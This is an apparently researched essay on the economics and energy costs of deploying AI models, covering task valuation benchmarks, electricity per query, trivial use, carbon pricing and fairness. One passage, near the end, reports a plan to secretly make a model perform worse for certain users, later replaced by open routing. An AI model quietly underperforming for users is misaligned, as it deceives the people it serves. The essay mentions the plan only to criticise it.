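This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) found that the median American would want $17,530 a year to go without search engines, far more than anyone would expect Google to charge for a subscription. The question is also about losing every AI tool at once. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude within a minute, so any one company's model is worth much less to users than having some model.

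Most importantly for deployment decisions, a monthly value can't be divided among individual answers. A person might get $90 of the $98 from one reply that explained a medical letter and very little from the other 299. The experiment supports keeping free chat available, but it doesn't show a company which features free users should get.

### Comparing outputs with paid human work

A more direct way to value an output is to find out what a person would charge for it, as OpenAI researchers did in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They asked professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to set tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's attempt with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1,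 matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

The paper also compares costs. An average task took an expert nearly seven hours, worth about $361. GPT-5 needed a few minutes and less than a dollar of tokens, which looks like a saving of several hundred times. But somebody has to check the result, which took about $86 of an expert's time, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert in about 39 per cent of cases, so having the model try once and a person repair the failures costs

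$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

That is a saving of about 15 per cent. Compute is a quarter of one per cent of the total. Doubling the model's token use would add 76 cents to the cost, while raising its success rate from 39 to 60 per cent would save about $76. For professional work like this, a company that withheld a better model because it used more compute would cost its customers far more than it saved them.

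GDPval has clear limits. Its tasks come with complete instructions, and the model gets one attempt and can't ask questions, unlike people in most jobs. OpenAI also designed the test and sells one of the products in it, although it is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's product scored highest.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for the cheaper Opus 5.5.

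These scores allow a crude cost comparison of the two models. If every success were worth the median $200, an attempt by Fable 5.2 would be worth about $83 on average and one by Opus 5.5 about $42. Fable would be the better choice if each attempt cost at most about $40 more than one by Opus. This comparison assumes that successes are as common on expensive projects as on cheap ones and that failures do no harm. A client who can't tell good work from bad will have to pay for checking, and may be worse off.

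A freelancer's fee is also an imperfect measure of value. It understates the work's value to the client, who presumably thought it was worth more than $200. But if agents can do two-fifths of these jobs cheaply, the market price will fall, and old fees will overstate what the output can earn. The index also excludes projects that need conversation with the client, and it counts partial work as worth nothing, even if a person could finish it in an hour.

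Some outputs can't be compared with the price of a person doing the same work. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours and helped identify a system of enzymes whose function researchers are still investigating. At Opus 5.5's list prices, the tokens would cost between $840, if all were input, and $4,200, if all were output. The result could be worth nothing or many millions of dollars, and a company would have had to decide whether to provide the compute before anyone knew.

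### What employers pay, and why some capped it

Businesses that buy tokens expect the outputs to be worth at least the price they pay. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that its existing customers as a group spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, even though many could have left at short notice.

Most office workers need little benefit to justify the cost. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code average under $75 a month. If an hour of their time costs an employer $50, the tool pays for itself once it saves 90 minutes a month. Coding is much more expensive. Twenty working days like Couch's typical day with Claude Code would cost $300 to $400, or six to eight hours of work at the same $50 rate.

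Some companies capped their employees' AI spending in 2026. A cap can make sense even when the outputs are worth more in total than they cost. Like a subscriber on a fixed fee, an employee pays nothing for the next answer, so they may run tasks that are worth less than the tokens they use. If four tasks each use $10 of tokens and are worth $50, $20, $5 and $1 to the employer, an employee with no limit might run all four and produce $76 of value for $40, a gain of $36. A $20 cap that left only the two best tasks would cut the value to $70 but raise the gain to $50.

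The cap works only if employees spend their allowance on the best tasks. If they ran the two worst tasks first, the employer would get $6 of value for $20. A cap may also reflect only a poor forecast. An engineer who used $400 would alarm a finance department that had budgeted $75 per person, even if the work were worth ten times what it cost.

Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year deals with a fixed minimum payment in exchange for cheaper tokens. A customer that hasn't yet used up its minimum pays nothing extra for another answer, and Anthropic pays no extra rent when it uses a prepaid chip to produce that answer. Both sides could then treat the answer as nearly free and have little reason to ask whether it was worth producing.

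Price can overstate value as well, because it measures only what an output is worth to the buyer. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Because those customers paid for their tokens, their outputs would have passed a cost test based on revenue alone.

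## How much trivial use adds to the total

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI can't tell from their spending which answers matter to them. Anyone estimating the cost of trivial use has to define it, then look for it in records of what people ask. Depending on the definition, trivial use makes up from less than 1 per cent to about 70 per cent of messages.

### What counts as trivial

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort messages from about 1.5 million conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. The model received each message along with the ten before it. It labelled the message's topic, whether it concerned work, and whether the user wanted information ("asking"), wanted something produced ("doing") or was only sharing a view or feeling ("expressing").

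None of these labels means "trivial", but some come close to what people usually mean by it. The United Nations University (UNU) reports the study's shares for the narrow categories, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports them for the broad ones.

| Possible definition of trivial use | Share of consumer messages, mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Games and role play | 0.4% |
| Relationships and personal reflection, including companionship | 1.9% |
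| All "expressing" messages, which would include greetings and thanks | 11% |
| Everything unrelated to work | about 70% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The games category is clearly too narrow, since it leaves out comic poems, which count as writing, and pictures made for fun, which count as multimedia. The non-work category is far too wide because it includes requests for help with a health problem or with learning algebra. OpenAI argues that such use has value that GDP doesn't count. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the survey in which Americans wanted $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month also suggests that this value exists.

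Companionship is the hardest case to judge. According to UNU, users were most satisfied with personal and reflective conversations and less satisfied with images and technical help. Judged by users' reactions, a chat about a break-up is less trivial than a failed attempt to fix a spreadsheet. Work can also be trivial, such as a memo that nobody needed, and the study has no classifier for that.

OpenAI released newer data in October 2026, covering a million messages a month from adults. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 spreadsheets in the release. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, was the largest topic in September 2026, with 28.1 per cent of requests. Help with programming, maths and data analysis had fallen from 13.5 to 4.6 per cent since July 2024, while requests involving images and other media had risen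 from 2.0 to 8.8 per cent.

The non-work share in this release rose from 48.4 to 67.8 per cent over the same period. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 study's figure of more than 70 per cent. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) explains that OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 messages and restated the earlier months. On the free plan, about three-quarters of requests were unrelated to work.

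The data cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that leaving out company accounts and the coding agent Codex probably understates business use, so the non-work share of everything OpenAI serves is probably lower. The sample also excludes people under 18, who may well play with chatbots more than adults do. OpenAI adds random noise to the figures to protect users' privacy. This noise hardly matters for a category with 70 per cent of messages but could matter for one with 0.4 per cent.

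A more serious limitation for a cost test is that the logs count messages, so a one-line joke and a request for a detailed picture each count once, however much compute they take to answer.

### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who estimated the median query at 0.31 Wh, also simulated a service that answers a billion ordinary queries a day. It would use 0.73 GWh (730,000 kWh) of electricity a day, or about 0.7 Wh per query.

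Multiplying the median by a billion gives 0.31 GWh, less than half the simulated total. Calculating a total requires the average, which includes the few long answers that barely affect the median.

In the simulation, long answers raise the average to about 0.56 Wh. Adding 31 per cent for uneven demand, spare machines and networking brings it to 0.73 Wh.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 per cent of the billion queries were trivial. Ending them would save

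0.4 × 0.7 GWh = 0.28 GWh a day.

| Share of queries that are trivial | Electricity saved by ending them |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (games and role play) | 0.003 GWh a day |
| 11% (all "expressing" messages) | 0.08 GWh a day |
| 40% (illustration) | 0.28 GWh a day |
| 70% (everything unrelated to work) | 0.49 GWh a day |

Saving 0.28 GWh a day is equivalent to a constant 12 megawatts, a little over 1 per cent of the power of a one-gigawatt data centre. At $0.08 per kWh, that electricity costs about $22,000 a day. The chip time is worth more, since 400 million answers at $0.00056 each would cost $224,000 a day, or $82 million a year. That is about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

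These estimated savings are probably too high for trivial chat, because they assume that a trivial query uses as much electricity as any other and that the company switches off or reuses the machines it no longer needs. If the machines stay on and idle, they still use some of that electricity.

Long-reasoning queries add much more to the total. When Oviedo and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the billion queries were long, the daily total rose to 1.7 GWh. The 900 million ordinary queries account for about 0.63 GWh of that, so the 100 million long ones use about 1.07 GWh (63 per cent of the total), or 10.7 Wh each.

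A company could save 0.28 GWh by answering 28 million of the long queries in the ordinary way, since each switch saves about 10 Wh. Ending 400 million ordinary chats would save the same amount. Better routing looks much easier than persuading people to give up that many chats, provided the company can tell which questions don't need long reasoning.

The 10 per cent is an assumption that Oviedo and colleagues chose so that long queries would produce roughly half of all tokens, as they do on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. ChatGPT's traffic could easily have a different mix. Oviedo and colleagues also calculate that efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times would cut the mixed total from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh, which would save more than three times as much energy as ending 400 million ordinary queries.

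### What politeness costs

In April 2025, an X user wondered how much OpenAI had lost on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Altman replied that it was "tens of millions of dollars well spent". Many people took this as a real estimate, though Altman gave no calculation and may not have been serious.

Adding "please" to a prompt takes almost no extra compute. It adds a token or so, and Wang and colleagues found that even 2,000 extra prompt tokens barely changed the energy used to produce an answer. A separate "thank you" message takes more because the model has to write a reply.

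In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy a language model uses to reply to a thank-you. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, running on an H100, the full text of 10,000 conversations that ended with a thank-you and let it write up to 256 tokens in reply to each. The average reply took 0.245 Wh, of which the H100 used 0.202 Wh and the processor and memory used the rest.

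That nearly matches Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt, but only by coincidence. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and Delavande and colleagues ran it one query at a time with 32-bit numbers, which is about the least efficient way to serve it. In an earlier test by the same three researchers, a batching server cut an 8-billion-parameter model's energy use by a factor of 12.5. The same reduction would bring the energy for a thank-you down to about 0.02 Wh, though a larger commercial model would use more.

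By their formulas, an output token in their set-up takes as much chip energy as about 35 prompt tokens. After a conversation of 1,000 tokens, a ten-token reply to a user's thanks ("You're welcome!" and a little more) would use about 0.085 Wh, three-quarters of it for processing the conversation again. A 100-token reply to the same message, with a summary and an offer of further help, would use about 0.30 Wh. A company could save energy by training its model to reply briefly and by storing the processed conversation so that the chip doesn't have to process it again.

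A generous upper estimate for Altman's figure starts from the 11 per cent of messages that only express something. If all of these were thank-yous, a service with a billion messages a day would handle 110 million of them:

- Electricity, at the measured 0.245 Wh: 27 MWh a day, or less than $800,000 a year
- Chip rental, at $0.00056 each: about $22 million a year

"Tens of millions" is far too high for electricity. Chip time could just about reach that figure, but only if every such message is a thank-you and every reply is as long as an ordinary 500-token answer.

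*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) compares styles of politeness. The more engaging styles often used more energy, but the absolute differences were small.

Playful chat uses about as little energy as thanking ChatGPT, even when it spreads widely. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a joke in which people told ChatGPT they were about to delete it and posted its farewell. One repost had more than 14 million views. If every view had led to one attempt at 0.7 Wh, the trend would have used about 10 MWh, or 1.4 per cent of the electricity for a day of a billion queries. The farewells drew on what ChatGPT remembered about each user, so the prompts may have been longer than usual, but even ten times the energy would have been a small amount spread over several days.

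### Casual pictures and video

Images made for fun are a heavier load. In March 2025, days after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, users flooded it with requests to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman wrote that "our GPUs [AI chips] are melting", and OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make.

Generating an image with Stable Diffusion XL, an open model, used 1.64 Wh on AI Energy Score's test machine. An H100 takes at least eight seconds to use that much energy, at a cost of about half a cent, eight times the cost of an ordinary chat answer. OpenAI's image generator is a different model and may need more or less.

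The limits of March 2025 were probably a response to a sudden peak in demand for chips, since electricity use is still moderate at this rate. In September 2026, multimedia requests made up 8.8 per cent of messages. If a billion messages included 88 million images at 1.64 Wh each, the images would use 0.14 GWh, about 18 per cent of the day's electricity. That likely overestimates the number of images, because OpenAI's multimedia category also includes requests to find or analyse pictures.

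OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia. It links the rise to the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

Generating a video takes far more energy than answering a chat. The open model HunyuanVideo used 322 Wh for a five-second clip, so a million such clips a day would take 0.32 GWh, more than the 0.28 GWh saved by ending 400 million trivial chats. On Forbes's assumptions, half a million Sora users would have made roughly that many clips.

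A joke might be worth the same to the person who makes it in text or on video, but the video takes hundreds of times more compute. A company that wants to limit the cost of trivial use would therefore save little by restricting what people talk about. It would save far more by limiting the type of output, without having to judge whether a conversation was worth having.

### Outputs nobody asked for

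Some products generate output that users didn't request. A search engine may put an AI summary above its results, and an email program may draft a reply before the user has decided to write one. Because people who search don't choose to generate the summaries, the number of summaries doesn't measure how much people want them.

Their energy use is also unknown. Google left its AI search summaries out of its 0.24 Wh figure and has published no separate one. Oviedo and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 billion web searches a day on the dominant search platforms. Suppose a fifth of them produced a summary and each summary used 0.24 Wh:

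10 billion × 0.2 × 0.24 Wh = 0.48 GWh a day

That would be well above the 0.28 GWh for 400 million trivial chats. The true number could be far lower, since a search company can use a small model and can reuse a stored summary for everyone who makes the same popular search, without running the model again.

The value of a summary depends on how many people use it. If a summary costs $0.00056 to produce and one searcher in twenty reads it, each summary that somebody reads costs 1.1 cents. The time readers save may still justify that cost, but clicks and page views don't measure the time saved, because someone who finds the answer in the summary has no reason to click.

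Requested answers also contain text that nobody asked for. *Cooking Up Politeness* reports that beyond a certain length, extra words added less and less information, whatever the model or style of conversation. Delavande and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poddar and colleagues in which keeping answers short saved up to 60 per cent of the energy. Applied to the billion ordinary queries, that maximum saving would be 0.42 GWh a day, and no questions would need to be refused.

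In these cases the company decides whether the model writes anything, and how much. It can test shorter answers or leave out summaries for a small group of users and see whether they mind, which is much more practical than trying to change what hundreds of millions of people ask.

### The rebound effect

Cheaper outputs may lead people to request more of them, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a billion queries a day use 0.7 GWh, and better chips halve the energy per query. With the same number of queries, the saving would be 0.35 GWh. If the lower cost leads people to send 1.4 billion queries, the total is 0.49 GWh and the saving is 0.21 GWh, so the rebound has cancelled 40 per cent of the expected saving. Above 2 billion queries, the service would use more electricity than before.

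Free users don't pay for queries, so a fall in the energy each query uses affects them only through the company, which can raise its usage limits, open a feature to free accounts or switch on longer reasoning by default. Much of any rebound in consumer AI use therefore depends on deployment decisions.

From June 2024 to June 2025, work messages on ChatGPT grew 3.4-fold and non-work messages eightfold. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures come from a 0.1 per cent sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, and only the earliest of those accounts had been open for six months when the data ended on 31 May.

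None of that proves a rebound. People might use ChatGPT more because they have learned what it can do or because the models have improved, and both could happen even if costs stayed the same. The rise in image requests after a new image model came out has the same problem. A proper test would compare similar users who faced different prices or limits, and these sources contain no such comparison.

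The evidence about developers' behaviour is more direct. Claude Fable 5.2's tokens were cheaper than its predecessor's, but at maximum effort it used so many more that each task cost about twice as much. Google's total electricity use kept growing by more than a quarter a year while the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell steeply. That total covers training and all of Google's services, so the rise can't be attributed to more efficient prompts alone.

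Oviedo and colleagues think past alarm about computing's electricity use is a reason for calm, because the forecasts behind it were far too high. A 1999 forecast predicted that the internet would use half of the American electricity supply by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2 per cent. A 2015 forecast predicted that data centres would use 8,000 TWh a year worldwide by 2030 (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours), but current estimates are 600 to 800 TWh. Efficiency improved much faster than the forecasters expected.

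That is a fair reason not to simply extrapolate from today's growth. But it doesn't show that efficiency will keep up this time, and even according to the same paper, lower energy per query can lead to more queries, longer answers and a higher total.

People's time limits trivial chat, because someone has to type each message and presumably wants to read the reply. If energy per query falls tenfold, the same people would have to chat ten times as much to cancel the saving, and few have the time. Agents and automatic summaries don't have this limit. One prompt to an agent can start dozens of queries, and a company can add a summary to a billion web pages overnight.

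### AI's total beside data-centre electricity

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if AI services answered 10 billion queries a day, as many as the dominant search platforms handle, they would use about 1.2 TWh a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the 183 TWh that the International Energy Agency estimates American data centres used in 2024, and about 5.5 per cent of the electricity that a company such as Microsoft or Google uses.

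The 1.2 TWh assumes that the efficiency gains have already arrived. It comes from the improved scenario, in which a billion ordinary queries use 0.33 GWh a day instead of 0.73. The same 10 billion queries come out higher under the other two scenarios in the paper:

| 10 billion queries a day | Electricity a year | Compared with US data centres in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, with efficiency gains | 1.2 TWh | about 0.7% |
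| Ordinary queries, without the gains | 2.7 TWh | about 1.5% |
| One in ten long, without the gains | 6.2 TWh | about 3.4% |

ChatGPT alone was answering 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. If 40 per cent of them were trivial and each of those used 0.7 Wh, they would use 0.26 TWh a year, or about 0.14 per cent of what American data centres used in 2024. The share may be even lower, because people all over the world send these queries and data centres outside the United States may answer some of them.

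Oviedo and colleagues, who work for a company that builds data centres, say that training, the speed of adoption and the concentration of new data centres in a few places strain power grids most, because these are harder to spread out than inference. Their totals leave out images, video and most of what agents do.

Agents may matter most of these. Hausfather's central estimate for eight weeks of heavy agent use was 170 kWh, or about 3 kWh a day. At that rate, a million people would use about 3 GWh a day, roughly eleven times what ending 400 million trivial chats would save. His range runs from 70 to 330 kWh, and even at the low end, a million people would use more than four times what ending those chats would save.

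## Arguments for and against a cost test

Under a cost test, a company deploys a model or feature if

Σ *v* > Σ *c* + *H*

where *v* is the value of one output to the person who receives it, *c* is the cost of producing that output, and *H* is the harm that all the outputs do to other people. The sums cover every output in a period, such as a day.

This test is broader than a profit calculation. It counts the value that free users get from a chatbot, which the company never receives as revenue, and pollution that the company may never be billed for. Because the formula adds up all the outputs, a product can pass when most of them are nearly worthless, as long as a few are worth a great deal.

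### When chips are scarce

When every chip is busy, producing one output means forgoing another, so the company has a reason to compare their value. In April 2026, Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that opportunity cost, not marginal cost, is the main problem for AI companies. A company that owns AI chips will run them all the time, so its decision is what to run on them. Microsoft's finance chief told investors that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have been above 40 per cent if Azure had received all the chips that came online over two quarters. Microsoft gave many of them to its own products and researchers.

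Microsoft made that choice without a formal cost test, which suggests that companies already weigh competing uses. But its chief executive cited profit margins and the long-term value of customers as the reasons, and these can favour different outputs than the formula does. For example, an hour on one server might produce either answers worth $50 to students who pay nothing or answers worth $10 to businesses that pay $8. A company seeking profit would serve the businesses, even though the formula favours the students.

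The opportunity cost also differs between companies. Thompson points out that Meta has no cloud business or business customers competing for its chips, so serving consumers costs it little in lost sales. OpenAI could use the chips that serve ChatGPT's free users to serve business customers instead. The same feature could therefore pass a cost test at Meta but fail it at OpenAI, which would make it hard for a regulator to set one cost limit for the whole industry.

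Electricity supply can be the bottleneck instead of chips. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) models a data centre's output as the lower of two ceilings:

tokens per second = min(compute ÷ compute per token, power ÷ energy per token) × utilisation

If a site runs out of power before it runs out of chips, buying more chips won't produce more tokens. Generating a 322 Wh video clip there displaces about 1,070 chat answers that use 0.3 Wh each. Those answers would sell for about $5.40 at GPT-4o's list price, while the clip's electricity costs 2.6 cents, so energy per output matters far more than it would if electricity were the only cost.

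It can be hard to tell which limit applies. For a 65-billion-parameter model on H100s, the paper finds that power would be the limit if the chips reached their theoretical speed, but compute is the limit at the speed they achieve in practice.

### Users who see no price

People on free or fixed-fee plans pay nothing for the next answer, so they have no reason to skip one that costs more to produce than it is worth. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (June 2026), Thompson cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly plan could buy $8,000 of Claude tokens at list prices, or $14,000 of tokens in OpenAI's Codex. If Anthropic spends about 15 cents to produce a dollar's worth of tokens, as its gross margin suggests, $8,000 of tokens cost it about $1,200, or six times the fee. Probably few subscribers use that much.

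Thompson thinks the companies subsidise these plans on purpose, to win developers and to collect records of real work that can help train better models. An output can therefore be worth something to the company even if the user barely values it, and a fair cost test would add that value to *v*. This is a good reason to offer a cheap plan but a weaker reason to leave it unlimited, since the thousandth similar session probably improves a model much less than the first.

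### Costs that fall on neighbours

Some costs fall on neither the user nor the company. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills. AEP Ohio, a power company, told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities have to build for the demand they forecast. If data centres then use less than forecast, regulators may let the utility recover the building costs from its other customers, so a household's bill can rise even if it uses no more electricity.

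A cost test for each output would be a clumsy remedy because much of the harm depends on how much power a company reserves, not on how it uses that power. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 must pay for 85. Faivre and Cen also consider a tax on electricity, which would encourage efficient models, and a tax on reserved capacity, which would encourage steadier demand. Utilities already measure electricity use, but separating AI from other computing is hard, and companies may move to places with lower taxes.

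Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, object that an earlier proposal to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would treat those running on clean power the same as those running on coal. They prefer a system in which companies receive a limited number of allowances and can sell any they don't need. Under one common version, each company gets allowances in proportion to its output and an efficiency benchmark. If the benchmark were 0.3 Wh per answer, a company that used 0.2 Wh could sell its allowances for the other 0.1 Wh.

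A test based on compute cost per output rewards a company for producing outputs efficiently, whether or not anyone wants them. It could reduce the energy used to generate search summaries that nobody reads, but it would give the company little reason to stop generating them.

### Whether a chat is too small to matter

The harm from carbon emissions can be priced directly. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190 for emissions in 2020, with a discount rate of 2 per cent, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. For a chat answer that uses 0.3 Wh on the grids that supply Google's data centres:

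- Carbon: 0.0003 kWh × 345 g = 0.10 g
- Harm: 0.10 g × $190 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00002

That is one 250th of the $0.005 list price of a GPT-4o answer. The result for more expensive outputs is similar:

| Output | Energy | Carbon harm at $190 a tonne | Cost or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | 0.3 Wh | $0.00002 | $0.00056 chip rental |
| Five-second HunyuanVideo clip | 322 Wh | $0.02 | $0.64 chip rental |
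| Day of coding with Claude Code | 1,300 Wh | $0.09 | $15 to $20 list price |

The carbon harm is a small share in every row because energy use and chip time rise together. An H100, with its share of the server and building, draws about a kilowatt and rents for about $2 an hour, so each kilowatt-hour it uses costs roughly $2 in rent and causes less than 7 cents of carbon harm. Adding that harm to the cost test could change a decision only if the feature was already within a few per cent of breaking even.

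The carbon price may be too low. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) says its estimates omit some kinds of climate damage and probably understate the total. A table of the agency's figures, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, gives $210 a tonne for emissions in 2025, or $360 at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. But the price would have to be about $5,400 a tonne for the carbon harm of a chat answer to equal the cost of renting the chips that produce it.

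Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, concludes that worrying about personal chatbot use distracts people from the changes that matter. He estimates that one prompt emits 0.28 g, including a share of training and manufacturing. On his figures, sending a thousand prompts a day would raise an average American's emissions by less than 1 per cent, and skipping one flight to Europe would save as much as skipping 10 million prompts.

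A common reply is that small harms can add up to large ones. The EPA recently left climate costs out of its analysis of repealing vehicle emissions standards, arguing that the effect on temperature was small compared with the uncertainty. The research institute Resources for the Future objected that small effects should still be counted because they accumulate. Its *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that the repeal produces a net gain of about $690 billion if climate damage is ignored and a net loss of $710 billion if it is included.

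Adding up the harm from chat doesn't reverse the result the way it did in the vehicle case, where the climate damage was larger than all the other effects put together. A billion answers a day at an average of 0.7 Wh would do about $46,000 of carbon damage a day, or $17 million a year. That is a good reason to charge the company for its emissions, but the value and cost of the answers add up too, and the harm is still only about a hundredth of the list price.

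### Whether a use needs a purpose

People who favour frugality think that using a resource needs a purpose, even when an output takes little compute, and that a smaller tool should do the job if it can. Mistral's advice to choose the smallest suitable model is a mild form of this idea. In Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, Hannah Ritchie considered the stricter rule of using chatbots only when she would really benefit from a more detailed answer. She stopped worrying after she looked at the data.

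A joke that is worth a cent to the reader and costs a twentieth of a cent to produce easily passes a cost test. A frugal person might still object if the reader would have been just as happy without it. Masley answers that people don't apply this standard anywhere else. A useless answer uses about 2 mL of water, and nobody removes that much from a cooking pot with a dropper to avoid waste.

He also argues that chatting often saves energy, because a person reading answers isn't driving or playing a video game. He estimates that printing a book takes about 5,000 Wh, so someone who reads it in six hours uses 833 Wh an hour. That comparison favors chatbots too much, since several people can read the same copy. The argument that chatting replaces other activities also doesn't apply to agents, which can work for hours while their user drives. Cheaper outputs may also lead people to request more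 of them.

The frugality argument for a cost test is most persuasive for outputs that nobody requested, such as automatic search summaries, because the company can't justify their cost by saying that users chose them.

A frugality rule for requested outputs requires somebody to decide which purposes are good enough, and companies are badly placed to do that. The most satisfied ChatGPT users were having personal conversations, which an outsider might easily dismiss as trivial. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson objects more broadly to companies controlling what people do with AI. He writes that brilliant people who were sure they knew what was good for everyone have a bad record, because faith in their own intentions led them to excuse harmful acts.

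His concern has some basis in how Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The company planned to secretly make the model less effective for users who asked for help building rival frontier models, which it expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After criticism, it switched to openly sending those requests to another model. The stated reason was safety, not cost, but a company could use the same methods to save compute on conversations it considered trivial, and users might not notice.

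Limits on video, shorter default answers and charges for long tasks would control costs without the company judging anyone's purpose.

### How a price changes the result

The usual alternative to a cost test is to charge for outputs. According to Bornstein and Bedi, a recent United Nations report recommends prices based on usage or results to encourage efficiency. They agree that this makes users more careful, but they don't think it gives companies enough reason to build more efficient models. They seem too doubtful about companies whose chips are fully used, since such a company can sell more outputs if each one takes less chip time. Their doubt is more convincing for pollution, which isn't among the company's costs.

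Suppose people make a million free video clips a day, and each costs $1.30 to produce, the estimated cost of a Sora clip. A tenth of the clips are worth $10 each to the people who make them, and the rest are worth 10 cents each. If the company charges $1.30 per clip, people stop making the 900,000 clips that are worth only 10 cents.

| Per day | Free clips | Clips at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
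| Value to the makers | $1,090,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Production cost | $1,300,000 | $130,000 |
| Value minus cost | −$210,000 | $870,000 |

The free app fails the cost test, so a company choosing only whether to deploy it would reject it. If the company charged for clips, the app would gain $870,000 a day, because it would lose 90 per cent of its clips but only 8 per cent of their value. A quota that halved every user's clips at random would only halve the loss, to $105,000 a day, because the average clip would still be worth $1.09 and cost $1.30.

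The yes-or-no result also depends heavily on a guess about how many clips are valuable. The free app would pass if 12.2 per cent of the clips, rather than 10 per cent, were worth $10, and nobody could estimate the share that accurately before launch. Charging for clips avoids this guess, because people show whether a clip is worth the price to them by paying or not paying. But someone who has never made a clip can't know whether it will be worth $1.30, which is a reason to give new users a few free ones.

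Charging the maker for a clip also ignores its value to other people. Suppose a clip costs $1.30 to generate and is worth 10 cents to its maker and 5 cents to each of 50 viewers. Its total value is $2.60, twice its cost, but the maker won't pay $1.30, so the clip won't be made unless the viewers or an advertiser can pay. Altman's remark that many Sora clips had very small audiences suggests that such clips were uncommon on Sora.

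Charging $1.30 per clip works even worse when people have very different incomes. Suppose 20,000 of the valuable clips would come from people who would enjoy them as much as anyone but can't afford the price. Losing those clips cuts the daily gain by $174,000. The company could provide them free at a cost of $26,000, but it would have to know who these people are. A free allowance for everyone would bring back many of the trivial clips.

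Harm to others is the most serious problem. Suppose one in a thousand of the paid clips is a fake that costs its victim $10,000. The 100 fakes would do $1 million of damage a day, turning the gain of $870,000 into a loss of $130,000. Adding the average harm of $10 to the price of every clip would raise it to $11.30 and drive away all the honest customers, but a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars would still pay. Blocking fakes of real people is a better answer than any price. Faivre and Cen similarly consider taxes unsuitable for harms to people's rights, such as privacy loss and discrimination.

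### Who gets the expensive answers

The fairness problem grows when a better answer takes much more compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens if developers improve their models mainly by spending more compute on each request. Developers used to improve models mainly by training bigger ones, and all users then got much the same service. With extra compute on each request, users who pay more get better answers. When Ord wrote, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version that used the most compute.

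Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this ends a kind of equality Andy Warhol saw in Coca-Cola, where the president and a person on the street corner drink the same thing. A cost test based on what people will pay would make the inequality worse. For example, two people might receive the same worrying medical letter and have an equal need for a careful explanation. One would pay $5 for it, and the other, who has a tenth of the income, would pay 50 cents. If the explanation costs $1 to produce, only the richer person gets it.

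At present, this is mostly a problem for agents and video. If an answer with reasoning takes 23 times the chip time of a chat answer, it costs about 1.3 cents, so a company could give everyone 20 a month for 26 cents per person. Couch's typical day of work with a coding agent would cost the company perhaps $2 to $3 if its costs were 15 per cent of the list price. That comes to $45 to $60 a month for twenty working days, and no company could provide that much use free to hundreds of millions of people.

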